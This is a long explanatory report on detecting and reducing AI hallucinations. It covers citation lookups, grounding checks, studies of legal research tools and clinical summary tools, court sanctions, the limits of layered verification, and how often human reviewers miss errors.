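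Some claims are never scored. Google's service skips sentences that it classifies as needing no check, such as "Here is what I found." Skipping filler is sensible, but the service might also skip "Yes, that's fine for her," which could be the most important claim in the reply. Dosing tables and text beyond a service's length limit can also go unscored. The hospital should log which parts of each answer were scored and treat the rest as unchecked.

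### Looking up whether the source exists

If an answer names something listed in an official register, a program can look it up. For example, it can check whether a DOI, the permanent code that publishers give to a paper, leads to a record, whether a software package appears in its public index, or whether a page number exists in the hospital's own guidelines. This kind of check needs no threshold and no model to judge the result, so it takes the least computation and is the most reliable one available.

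The program extracts the identifier from the answer, looks it up in the register and compares the record with the citation. This comparison matters because a model can attach a real DOI to an invented title. Checking the title, first author and year catches most of these mismatches.

A failed lookup doesn't always mean the model invented the citation. The model may have misspelled a real name, or the register may be incomplete, which is a bigger problem for court decisions than for DOIs. Holding the answer until a person has checked the citation is safer than deleting it.

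Confirming that a cited case or software package exists does not show that the answer is right. The case may concern a different point of law, or a later court may have overruled it. An attacker may have registered the package after noticing that models kept inventing its name. When models answered Fan and colleagues' research questions with web search, even a perfect lookup would have missed most of the hallucinated claims, because those claims cited real sources.

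A checker can look up numbers in the same way, by searching the source for "40 mg", but the match should be exact. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a check that uses both exact and approximate matching of values. Approximate matching suits names with variant spellings but is risky for doses, since "20 mg" and "200 mg" differ by one character.

Exact matching can also miss hallucinated values and flag sound ones. In the hospital example, "40 mg" appears on the tarvedine page whether or not it's the right dose for this patient. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) studied the values that AI agents fill in when they call other software. In its main test, 73% of the sound values appeared in the conversation, but so did 51% of the hallucinated ones. A check that flagged every value missing from the conversation would therefore catch only about half of the hallucinated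 values and wrongly flag about a quarter of the sound ones.

Lookups can catch some errors that a grounding check misses. If a hospital keeps a register of its guidelines with the date of each current version, a program can reject any answer that cites an older version, so that staff don't receive an outdated dose.

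## What happened in legal and clinical use

Courts publish their decisions, so a lawyer who files an invented case usually leaves a public record. Hospitals publish far less, and most evidence about their systems comes from studies in which clinicians compared AI summaries with patients' charts. In both fields, inventions have been easier to catch than misreported real sources or omitted facts.

### Three legal research tools

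Magesh and colleagues ran the first preregistered test of commercial legal research tools, filing their questions with an independent registry beforehand. In spring 2024 they put 202 questions to three products that retrieve documents and answer from them. Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research search court decisions and statutes. Ask Practical Law AI, from Westlaw's parent company Thomson Reuters, searches only practice guides written by the company's own lawyers.

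Eighty of the questions were general research questions, some from bar exam courses. Seventy depended on the place or date, such as whether one federal appeals court requires employers to accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. Thirty were about plain facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a false assumption. In one, the user wants a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on someone's solar panels.

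An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer, didn't address the question, or made correct statements without citing a source.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers (calculated) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
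| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% | 175 words |

Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate only because it gave so few complete answers. Nearly half of the complete answers it gave were wrong or misgrounded.

Westlaw's hallucination rate partly reflects the length of its answers. If Lexis+ AI had written 350 words per answer with the same risk per word, its rate would have been about 26%. The difference in length would then account for roughly half the gap between the two.

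The rates are fairly rough. With 202 questions, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points for Lexis+ AI and 6 for Westlaw. Another expert regraded 48 answers and disagreed with the original grade on seven. The questions were deliberately varied rather than drawn from lawyers' actual searches, so a firm's own rate could be higher or lower.

GPT-4, answering from memory, hallucinated on 43% of the same questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, so comparing the two is the closest the study comes to testing what retrieval adds. The 10-point gap between them is only just larger than chance could produce. Magesh and colleagues also told GPT-4, but not the commercial tools, to avoid hedging unless absolutely necessary, which may have made GPT-4 look worse.

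The vendors had promised much more. A Thomson Reuters executive said in February 2024 that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in the Westlaw product, and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Their best defence is that they meant "hallucination" in a narrower sense. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use it only for invented cases and laws, though another used it for any plausible but false response. LexisNexis's links did lead to real documents. But Magesh and colleagues point out that, by that standard, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would never hallucinate.

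### Real cases, wrong law

Most of the errors that Magesh and colleagues describe in detail involve real cases. These four show how differently a citation can go wrong:

| The tool's answer | Why it is wrong | What a checker would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Westlaw: in *Robers v. U.S.*, the Supreme Court decided that a lender who receives the collateral has got back part of the loan money | The Court decided the opposite | The passage with the ruling |
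| Westlaw: in *Bragg v. Linden Research*, the court recognised players' full rights in what they made in the game Second Life | The court was describing an announcement by the defendant, the company behind the game | The sentences around the quotation |
| Lexis+ AI: a Missouri law makes unauthorised camping on state land a misdemeanour, citing *Byrd v. State* | The Missouri Supreme Court struck the law down in *Byrd* | The outcome of the case |
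| Lexis+ AI: the "undue burden" standard still governs abortion cases, citing *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds* | The US Supreme Court abandoned that standard in *Dobbs* in 2022 | Later rulings that affect the cited case |

An exact lookup would pass all four answers because the cited cases exist. A grounding check should catch the first if it receives the right page. It could easily pass the third, since the opinion in *Byrd* describes the camping law before striking it down. Checking the fourth requires information from outside the cited case.

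Westlaw's KeyCite service puts a red flag on a case that is no longer good law on at least one point. In several answers, Westlaw's AI tool gave a rule from an overruled case and cited nothing for it, so a lawyer who wanted to check the rule had no link to follow. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool wrote its statements first, added citations afterwards and left out any case with a red flag. If they are right, a filter meant to keep bad law out of the answers removed only the citations to it.

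Complete inventions were less common. In one, Westlaw's tool described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist.

The products have changed since 2024, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution with the study, which seems to have tested older versions. The study's rates may well be out of date, but hallucinations persist. The two models in Fan and colleagues' test failed to support about a third of their legal claims, even with web search. In *United States v. Farris*, which a federal appeals court decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a Westlaw product. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the court wrote that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

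### A list of court cases

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material that AI made up. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed, which Charlotin describes as a judgment call.

The list had 206 cases in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025) and 1,455 on 17 May 2026. By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to Vaquill. It grew by about four cases a day up to May and five a day since then, though some may be older decisions that Charlotin found late.

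Vaquill downloaded the data and counted the US entries. Of these, 885 involve people representing themselves and 587 involve a lawyer. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

This growth doesn't show that the tools are getting worse. Nobody knows how many court filings lawyers prepare with AI, so we can't calculate an error rate. If lawyers used AI ten times as much and the error rate halved, the list would still grow five times as fast. Judges and opponents have also learned to look for invented cases, so they probably find a larger share of them. Charlotin, quoted by MPR News, suspects that there are many more cases than the list contains.

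The list can't be used to rank the tools either, because only 117 of the 587 entries involving lawyers name one. About 57 of those name ChatGPT or another GPT model, which may reflect how many people use them. Roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers, so a firm that bans ChatGPT but trusts every other tool would still be relying on some that appear in these cases.

The entries probably overstate how much of the problem is fabrication. An opponent can check in a minute or two whether a case exists, but has to read a real case to see that a brief misdescribes it. Many misdescriptions presumably go unnoticed or are mistaken for ordinary bad lawyering.

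Charlotin records ten fabricated cases and seven misrepresented ones in *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made the problem famous in 2023. When the court and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers produced what they said were copies of the opinions, but ChatGPT had written those too. The lawyers had in effect asked the model to check its own work. A search of any case-law database would have found no cases under the fabricated names. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had stood by the false cases after the court raised the problem.

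### Invented witnesses in a murder appeal

Most entries on the list concern invented court decisions. A case that reached the New Mexico Supreme Court in 2026 concerned invented evidence.

Stephen Aarons, a defence lawyer with more than 40 years' experience, was appealing a client's murder conviction. According to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, which carries a Reuters report, he gave ChatGPT a computer-generated trial transcript and other case materials. He told the court he had expected "a bulletproof summary". The brief he filed contained made-up police testimony and nonexistent witnesses. The court pointed to apparently fictional statements that the gunman wore dark pants and a white shirt. Internet For Lawyers' *New Mexico Attorney Disciplined for Improper ‘Supervision’ of Generative AI Output* reports that the brief also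 included made-up testimony from at least one real witness.

On 9 September 2026 the court held Aarons in contempt, fined him $5,000 and referred him to a disciplinary board. It had already moved the appeal to a public defender. Aarons said he had made an honest mistake and hadn't understood how far AI could invent facts.

ChatGPT invented material in this case even though it had been given the trial record. The record's length may have contributed. A trial transcript can run to thousands of pages, and in Roig's tests most models fabricated more as their documents got longer. If the files were longer than the model could read at once, some of the transcript may also never have reached it.

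Nobody checked the brief against the official transcript. Searching the court's witness list for every witness named in the brief would have exposed the invented people within minutes. It would not have exposed the false testimony attributed to the real witness, whose name is on the list. To catch that, the brief needs a page and line number for every statement about the evidence, and someone has to read each cited page. Software can help by having the model quote the transcript and then searching the transcript for the exact words.

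The citation checkers that law firms now buy would not have found any of this, because they look up cases and statutes, and the false material here was testimony. A firm should list the kinds of fact its documents contain and decide which record to check each one against. For an appeal, those records are the transcript, the exhibits and the case law.

Speech recognition misspells names, so matching against a machine-made transcript will also raise some false alarms for a person to clear.

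### Summaries of patients' records

Epic, whose software holds the patient records of many US hospitals, offers doctors a tool that summarises long hospital stays. Bodanki and colleagues evaluated the tool across a seven-hospital system in an August 2026 preprint, which Yesil Science summarises in *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026).

Researchers collected 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters and built a detector that splits each summary into single facts and looks for hallucinations among them. They developed the detector on 30 summaries and tested it on another five, where it agreed with doctors on 96.95% of 295 facts. In the remaining 671 summaries, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 facts.

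The headline's "twelve percent of time" is a rate per fact, though it reads as if about one summary in eight had a problem. The average summary contained about 60 facts, about seven of them flagged. Unless the errors were heavily concentrated in a few summaries, hardly any summary can have been free of them.

The detector's mistakes make the figure uncertain. If it disagreed with doctors on about 3% of facts throughout, always in the same direction, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 15%. Five summaries are also weak evidence that the detector is accurate, and if 12% of the facts were wrong, a detector that flagged nothing would still have been right about 88% of them.

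Asking for the summary again often gave a different one. Of 385 pairs of regenerated summaries, 32.7% were identical word for word, and 37.9%, including the identical ones, had the same meaning. When the wording changed, the meaning nearly always changed too. Two doctors using summaries of the same patient could therefore start from different facts.

The tool also used, on average, only 5.8% of the notes available for each patient. Hospital notes repeat one another a great deal, so skipping 94% of them doesn't mean losing 94% of the information. But the tool cannot report something that appears only in a note it didn't use. If the only mention of a patient's poor kidney function is in such a note, the summary will leave it out, and the next doctor could prescribe 40 mg of tarvedine instead of 20 mg. A grounding check would miss this omission, as it misses others.

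Of the clinicians who answered a survey, 97.8% found the tool easy to use and 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little verification. Yesil Science interprets the second figure as scepticism. It could equally be a warning, because nearly half the respondents were comfortable doing little checking of summaries that averaged seven flagged facts each.

### What the model leaves out

Bodanki and colleagues' published results, as summarised, don't include a rate of omissions. Two other studies measured both kinds of error. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari and colleagues had clinicians label sentences in model-written notes from 18 set-ups. The figures below for that study come from *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*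 (2025) tested GPT-4, an older model, on 100 emergency visits at the University of California, San Francisco.

| Study | What it counted | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 12,999 sentences | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| San Francisco emergency visits | 100 summaries | 42% | 47% |

The two hallucination rates are compatible, though they look far apart. If each sentence had an independent 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, a 37-sentence note would have a 42% chance of containing at least one.

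Omissions were more common than hallucinations in both studies. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians who used another record-based summary tool gave 147 sets of comments, and the inaccuracies they reported were also more often missing or confusing information than invented information. This is a little surprising, because a reader can't see what a summary leaves out, but the doctors presumably knew the patients or looked in the chart.

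How often a system hallucinates doesn't show how much harm its errors could cause. Asgari and colleagues judged 44% of the hallucinations serious enough that they could affect a patient's diagnosis or care. One example from the ten physicians was a summary that described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the notes had "moderate", which could lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. In San Francisco, however, errors averaged only 0.57 on a harm scale that goes up to 7, and only three reached the level of possible permanent harm.

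GPT-4's hallucinations were most common in the plan for the patient's care, and its omissions in the physical examination and the account of the present illness. A doctor with two minutes to check a summary could therefore compare the plan with the orders, then look for missing examination findings.

### Drafts before and after a doctor's review

The safeguard for clinical summaries is nearly always a doctor who reads the draft and signs it. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, describes a trial in a children's emergency department that measured which errors this review removes. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to discharge documents either assembled by staff from a template or drafted by an open-weight model. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with an AI draft.

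| Error in the AI drafts | Before review | Removed by doctors | Left in the final document (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported additions | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Wrong expansions of abbreviations | 22 | 6 | 16 |

The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so they were not just approving them. They removed most of the additions, which stand out to someone who has just seen the child. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice. "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, and either looks natural in a medical note.

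This error has a simple remedy. The hospital can keep a list of approved abbreviations, each with one meaning, and have a program expand them, or it can tell the model to leave unlisted abbreviations as the doctor wrote them. Doctors would then have fewer of these errors to find.

None of the final records contained a discrepancy that the researchers rated as seriously consequential. But with only 58 AI-drafted cases, the true rate could be as high as about 5%. The AI drafts made no measurable difference to how well families understood the instructions.

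Other studies have had conflicting results on whether AI drafts are better or worse than doctors' own, with the AI doing better in the largest. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that reviewers checked 645 summaries by GPT-4o mini and 649 by clinicians against the full records from five London hospital sites. They gave 26.2% of the AI summaries a score of 3 or more for potential harm from missing or incorrect information, compared with 45.1% of the clinicians' summaries. They were also more willing to sign the AI summaries with few or no edits.

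In a pilot with 100 admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York, doctors also edited AI summaries less than physician-written ones, but senior doctors found more errors in the AI summaries (*How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, Becker's Hospital Review). Light editing can therefore mean either that a draft is good or that the editor missed its mistakes. The London result on sign-off has the same weakness, but the London harm scores are stronger evidence because the reviewers had the whole record.

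The two studies' results may also differ because of the patients. Half of those in London stayed for three days or less, so their records were presumably short. Doctors on a busy shift may be less thorough than the reviewers, who worked on old cases and had no ward to run. Still, the clinicians' score is a reminder that a hospital should compare an AI summary with the summaries it gets now, which can be poor.

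Checking also takes up much of the time that drafting saves. In a Stanford pilot of MedAgentBrief, doctors thought they were saving more than ten minutes per discharge summary, but the system's logs showed an average of 2.9 minutes, according to TechTarget. Stanford's researchers think the doctors overestimated the time saved because revising a draft felt easier than writing one. That ease benefits tired staff, but a hospital that plans on saving ten minutes per summary may leave its doctors too little time to check the drafts. In one summary, the tool failed to mention that the patient had already completed a nine-day course of antibiotics (Stanford University, 2026). Independent reviewers judged that this omission posed no risk to the patient, and the pilot reported no severe harm.

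### How the two fields differ

A lawyer or their opponent can look up a cited case in a public or commercial database, but there is no public copy of a patient's record to check against. The hospital's software can compare a drug or test result with the chart, but nobody outside the hospital can repeat the check, and the chart may be wrong. This difference between law and medicine is smaller than it first appears, because lawyers also work from private or little-read records, as Aarons did.

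Legal and clinical documents differ more in who reads them. A legal brief goes to an opponent who gains from finding a mistake and then to a judge who can punish it. A discharge summary goes to a family doctor who wasn't at the hospital and has no reason to look for errors. Patients may read it too, but few could tell if an abbreviation had been expanded incorrectly.

A false citation in a court filing often comes to light within weeks or months, while the case is still open. A false diagnosis in an AI-written patient summary can stay in the record for years, and later doctors may copy it into their own notes, which makes it look better supported than it is. If nobody traces a bad outcome back to the summary, the hospital never learns that the tool made a mistake. To find out whether its tool is accurate, a hospital has to compare a sample of finished summaries with the charts, because a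 lack of complaints isn't evidence of accuracy.

Omissions are also more dangerous in medicine than in law. A lawyer who leaves out an unfavourable ruling may mislead the court and breach a professional duty, but the other side has every reason to bring it up. A clinical summary that leaves out an allergy has no opposing side to point out the gap. A hospital can reduce this risk by requiring every summary to cover a fixed list of items, such as allergies, kidney function, current drugs and unfinished treatment. A program can then pull each item from the chart and check that the summary mentions it. This works only for facts that staff record in a structured form, so it will miss something a nurse mentioned once in a free-text note.

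### Who has to check

In US courts, the person who signs a filing is responsible for its content. In December 2025, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $7,500 for false quotations and misstated cases, and did not need to decide whether AI had produced them. "The signatory attorney is responsible for the content of the brief," the judges wrote, according to Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025). In a Delaware case, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over invented authorities but fined only two of them. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third, a local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for it.

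Under Formal Opinion 512, the American Bar Association's main guidance on generative AI, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task, according to Vaquill's account of the opinion. The opinion doesn't prescribe a particular check, but it requires managing lawyers to set clear policies on what staff may use. A firm could reasonably let staff skim an AI summary of documents for internal use and still require them to open every source used for a court filing.

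UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2026 change to court rules (No. SC2026-0673) that requires filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". A program can do most of the work of confirming that the authorities exist, but confirming that they are accurately cited requires reading the cases. This second requirement covers the kind of error that Magesh and colleagues found most often.

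Courts disagree on whether lawyers should have to certify how they used AI. By May 2024, more than 25 federal judges had issued orders requiring lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI, according to Magesh and colleagues. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered but rejected a certification rule for its whole region, while the Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certification requirement on one firm it had sanctioned. In August 2026, a New Mexico court committee was still writing separate guidelines for lawyers, court staff and people who represent themselves (KANW, 2026).

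How lawyers respond to a discovered error also affects the penalty. In *Lnu v. Blanche* in June 2026, the Ninth Circuit told lawyers to alert the court and the other side at once and to disclose where the error came from. It fined each of the lawyers in that case $2,500, suspended them from practising before it for six months, and wrote that an early admission might have reduced the penalty. Vaquill reports that lawyers in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* deleted the fake cases from their filing but kept the statements of law those cases had supposedly supported. The court called this a cover-up. Software that removes an unverifiable citation but keeps the sentence would produce the same kind of filing, so it should either mark the sentence as unsupported or remove it too.

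In medicine, *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* likewise makes the physician responsible for verifying the summary. But a signature records only that a doctor approved the text. Having both the unedited drafts and the final versions let researchers in the children's emergency trial see which errors doctors had missed. A hospital that overwrites each draft when the doctor signs loses that evidence. It should keep both versions and have someone compare a sample of them with the charts each month.

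## Combining the measures in one system

Each check that a hospital adds to its assistant costs money, delays answers and produces false alarms. How much a new check helps depends on how many errors it catches that the existing checks miss.

### The steps in order

The measures that prevent errors come first, because they change which errors the later checks have to catch. After each step, the hospital should rerun its local test and look at the answers that changed.

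1. **Choose the model.** Run two or three candidates on the local test, with the guidelines attached, and count wrong answers and needless refusals. A hospital whose contract allows only one model can skip the comparison, but it still needs the test to find its starting error rate.

2. **Ground the answer.** Get the right guideline pages into the prompt, filtered by patient group. The search is unnecessary if the user has already pasted in the whole source, for example a letter to summarise.

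3. **Set the decoding.** Use a low temperature for copying facts into a fixed format, and otherwise start from the vendor's recommended setting. Skip this step if the model ignores the setting or the test shows no difference.

4. **Run exact lookups.** Have a program confirm that the cited page exists and is the current version, that the quoted sentence is on it, and that the dose is one the hospital allows. Skip this only if the answers contain nothing that a program can look up.

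5. **Run a grounding check.** This adds little if a person will compare every answer with the source anyway, or if errors are already so rare that nearly every flag is a false alarm. If there is no source text, sampling several answers or a verification chain can take its place.

6. **Withhold doubtful answers or send them to a person.** Skip this for questions where a mistake costs little and the user can see the source.

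7. **Log and retest.** Keep the question, the retrieved pages, the model version, the draft, the check results and the final answer. Each month, have a pharmacist label a random sample that includes answers no check flagged, because the flagged ones alone can't show what the checks miss. Only a one-off job in which someone reads every output can do without this.

The lookups in step 4 should run automatically, because a model that can choose whether to use a tool may skip it. *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes an assistant that assesses new connections to a power grid and uses separate software for the calculations. When someone asked how much power one connection point could take, the model DeepSeek-R1 skipped the software and replied "approximately 127 MW", although the verified limit was 3.9 MW. The developers added three layers of defence, including a final check on the numbers in each reply,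 and then detected no ungrounded numbers in replies to their test prompts.

### Why miss rates don't simply multiply

If three checks each miss 30% of wrong answers and fail independently, then $1{,}000 \times 0.3^3 = 27$ of 1,000 wrong answers get through all three. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same rule for attacks on a system. If the layers fail independently, an attack gets past all of them with probability $\prod_i m_i$, where $m_i$ is the miss rate of layer $i$.

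Now suppose that 200 of the 1,000 errors are invisible to all three checks. Each check still misses 300 errors overall, so it misses those 200 and 100 of the other 800, which is 12.5%. The number that gets through is

$$200 + 800 \times 0.125^3 = 201.6,$$

or about 202.

| Checks in use | Errors left if the checks are independent | Errors left if 200 are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| One | 300 | 300 |
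| Two | 90 | 213 |
| Three | 27 | 202 |
| Four | 8 | 200 |

In the right-hand column, the third check catches 11 errors and the fourth catches one or two. A vendor could truthfully advertise 70% recall for each of these checks. To find the overlap, the hospital has to run all its checks on the same labelled wrong answers and count the answers that every check misses.

Overlap between checks, by contrast, reduces the total number of false alarms. If three checks each wrongly flag 10% of sound answers, independently of one another, at least one check flags $1 - 0.9^3 = 27\%$ of them, or 233 of the hospital's 860 sound answers. If the checks all flag the same sound answers, the number stays at 86. The worst combination is therefore checks that miss the same errors but raise false alarms on different answers.

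One compromise is to act only when at least two of the three checks flag an answer. If false alarms are independent, this wrongly flags about 24 of the 860 right answers. It lets through 216 of the 1,000 errors if the checks also miss errors independently, and 234 if none of the checks can detect 200 of them. A single check lets through 300.

### How much real checkers overlap

Evidence suggests that language models tend to make the same mistakes as one another when they act as checkers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judge models from seven families on three sets of questions about how two texts relate, such as whether one follows from the other. A grounding check requires much the same judgement. Because of their shared mistakes, the nine judges provided only as much information as about 2.2 independent votes, and the panel did not do meaningfully better than its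 best single member.

For $n$ equally correlated votes, the usual formula for the effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between any two. Getting 2.2 votes from nine judges implies a $\rho$ of about 0.39. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would carry only about 2.6 votes. The hospital should therefore spend its money on a different kind of check, such as a lookup, before it buys a second judge model.

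The problem is older than language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts how Knight and Leveson tested whether programs that people had written independently, from the same specification, would fail independently. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

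*Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026), a review of systems built from AI agents, leaves open whether the layers of such systems fail independently enough to give real assurance. It also cites a setting where judge models' confident errors rose from 1.5% to 7.9% on elaborately written wrong answers.

In the hospital, several kinds of error could pass every layer:

- **The guideline is out of date.** The hospital's page still gives tarvedine's old daily maximum of 120 mg. The model repeats it, the grounding check approves it, and a pharmacist who opens the link also sees 120 mg.
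- **Someone mistyped the guideline.** If "20 mg" became "200 mg" when staff typed out a scanned table, every check compares the answer with the wrong number. A separate list of maximum doses would catch this one.
- **The question leaves out a fact.** If the nurse doesn't mention that the patient's kidneys are failing, 40 mg is a correct answer to the question and the wrong dose for the patient.

More model calls won't fix any of these. The first needs someone to compare the guidelines with the manufacturer's current information, and the third needs a form with a question about kidney function.

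### Experiments that add or remove one measure

Few studies test several measures in the same system, and those that do rarely use a leading model. One often-repeated lesson is that an extra step can make answers worse.

Freeman and colleagues tested five ways of improving prompts for industrial tasks, each in 100 runs of one fixed task. In each run, GPT-5 compared the result with a plain answer to the same request.

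| Method | Better than the plain answer | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| Add a description of each machine part to the prompt | 100 | 0 |
| Split the job among four calls, each with one task | 80 | 1 |
| Add a glossary of technical abbreviations | 77 | 1 |
| Repeat until two answers in a row are similar | 75 | 7 |
| Extract the facts first, then write from those facts alone | 34 | 41 |

The last method failed because the extraction step dropped some requirements, such as monitoring and documentation. When the writing step also received the original request, the method did better than the plain answer in eight of ten runs. The same failure could happen at the hospital if one call summarised a guideline for another and left out the kidney rule.

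The rest of the ranking is weak evidence. GPT-5 both wrote and judged the answers, and it may have preferred longer ones. A person reviewed 20 of the results for the top method and agreed they were more useful, though less strongly than GPT-5 did. Freeman and colleagues also tested the methods on different tasks and never combined all five, so the table can't show what each would add to the others.

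Chen, Wongso and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Stage Verification-Centric Framework for Mitigating Hallucination in Multi-Modal RAG*, added measures one at a time. Their system answers questions about photographs, many taken with smart glasses. They built it for a contest in which a wrong answer cancelled out a right one and declining to answer scored zero. The full system drafts one answer with documents and one without, checks whether the two agree, and then runs a form of verification chain.

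| Set-up | Right | Hallucinated | Unanswered | Right minus hallucinated (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 27.88% | 62.50% | 9.62% (calculated) | −34.6 |
| Strict-check variant | 3.85% | 0.96% | 95.19% | 2.9 |
| Full system | 14.42% | 2.88% | 82.70% (calculated) | 11.5 |

The full system removed 95% of the hallucinated answers and 48% of the right ones. That is a good trade for a small model that is usually wrong, but it would be a poor one for many of the hospital's questions. At the same rates, the hospital would stop 95 wrong answers and lose about 415 right ones, more than four for each wrong answer stopped. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 104 questions, so the last two rows may differ by only two hallucinated answers, one versus three.

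Whether verification helps can depend on how the original answer was produced. *RAC* (2024) describes a system that uses retrieved documents to correct an answer statement by statement. The study compared correcting every statement with verifying the statements first and correcting only those that seemed false. If the original answer also came from retrieved documents, verifying first was better because it avoided needless corrections that introduced new errors. If the model had answered from memory, verifying first usually made the result worse because it blocked needed corrections.

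Wider retrieval can add wrong answers as well as correct ones. *KERAG* (2025) tested a system that searches a network of linked facts. Extending the search from directly linked facts to everything it could reach cut unanswered questions from 30% to 7% and raised accuracy by 15 points. The other 8 points must have been wrong answers, about a third of the extra answers. Filtering the results before passing them to the model reduced hallucinations.

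Two other studies removed checking steps and found modest effects. In *Enhancing Factual Accuracy and Citation Generation in LLMs via Multi-Stage Self-Verification* (2025), hallucinations rose from 12% to 17% and accuracy fell from 83% to 78% without the model's check of its own claims. *An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation* (2026) removed parts of a system that identifies people's emotions. Its F-score fell by 2.1 points without retrieval of earlier examples, 1.2 without a check that one text supports another, and 0.5 without a model that criticises the drafts. Differences this small on 480 test samples could be partly chance, and the task is very different from answering medical questions. Still, the order of the effects is a reason to get retrieval working well before adding a model to criticise drafts.

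### The human reviewer's miss rate

Human review adds another layer, but reviewers also miss errors, and they miss some kinds more often than others. In the trial at a children's emergency department, doctors missed 18% of the unsupported additions and 73% of the wrongly expanded abbreviations.

These doctors were at least reading the drafts. If people check only a share $q$ of answers and miss a share $m$ of the errors in those, the miss rate of the whole layer is

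$$1 - q(1-m).$$

A nurse who opens the source for half the answers, and then misses 20% of the errors, misses 60% overall.

Only about half of users may check a chatbot's answers when offered a way to do so. In a Penn State study of false health advice from a chatbot, which had 477 participants, only about half the people used the fact check on offer, according to *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Век. People trusted the chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong", the researchers told McVerry (2026) in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. They think verification tools can restore some of the lost scepticism.

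Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, also found that people relied on wrong chatbot answers despite having fact-checking tools. Some participants always checked and others never did. A warm tone made people more likely to agree with wrong answers. If hospital staff behave the same way, an average checking rate of 50% could mean that checking protects half the nurses well and the other half not at all.

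Neither study tested pharmacists at work, who know more and have more at stake. But polished writing seems to mislead both people and judge models, so a human reviewer may miss some of the same errors as the earlier checks. A plain answer format, with the dose next to the source sentence, has less polish that could mislead the reviewer.

The hospital can measure how often its reviewers miss errors by planting known errors among the answers they check, with safeguards to keep those answers from reaching nurses. If pharmacists miss 10 of 50 planted errors, their miss rate is 20%, plus or minus 11 percentage points. The hospital can also make the review more independent by having the pharmacist work out the dose from the page before seeing the assistant's draft. A program then compares the two doses, and the pharmacist checks again if they differ.

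### The report that KPMG withdrew

In October 2025, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG published a report on customer service and AI agents, with short case studies of companies around the world. It withdrew the report in June 2026, after UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London told the *Financial Times* that the report's descriptions of their AI use were wrong, according to *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026).

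GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined the report's 45 citations. Only five accurately pointed to real sources. Twenty-eight cited real sources with false titles or other false details, and 12 were too vague or flawed to trace. GPTZero sells a citation-checking tool, so it gains from finding such errors, but it published its verdict on each citation.

Those verdicts show how the layers would have performed. GPTZero could assess 33 of the citations against a likely source. The source supported the claim in 12 cases, partly supported it in seven and didn't support it in 14. One claim about AI agents cited an article that used "agents" to mean human employees. Another cited a 2019 railway press release that didn't mention AI.

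Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its claim. An exact lookup would have caught most of the false titles but passed the four accurate citations that didn't fully support their claims. A grounding check with the full sources could have caught many of the unsupported claims. So could a person reading the 45 sources, which would take less than four hours at five minutes each.

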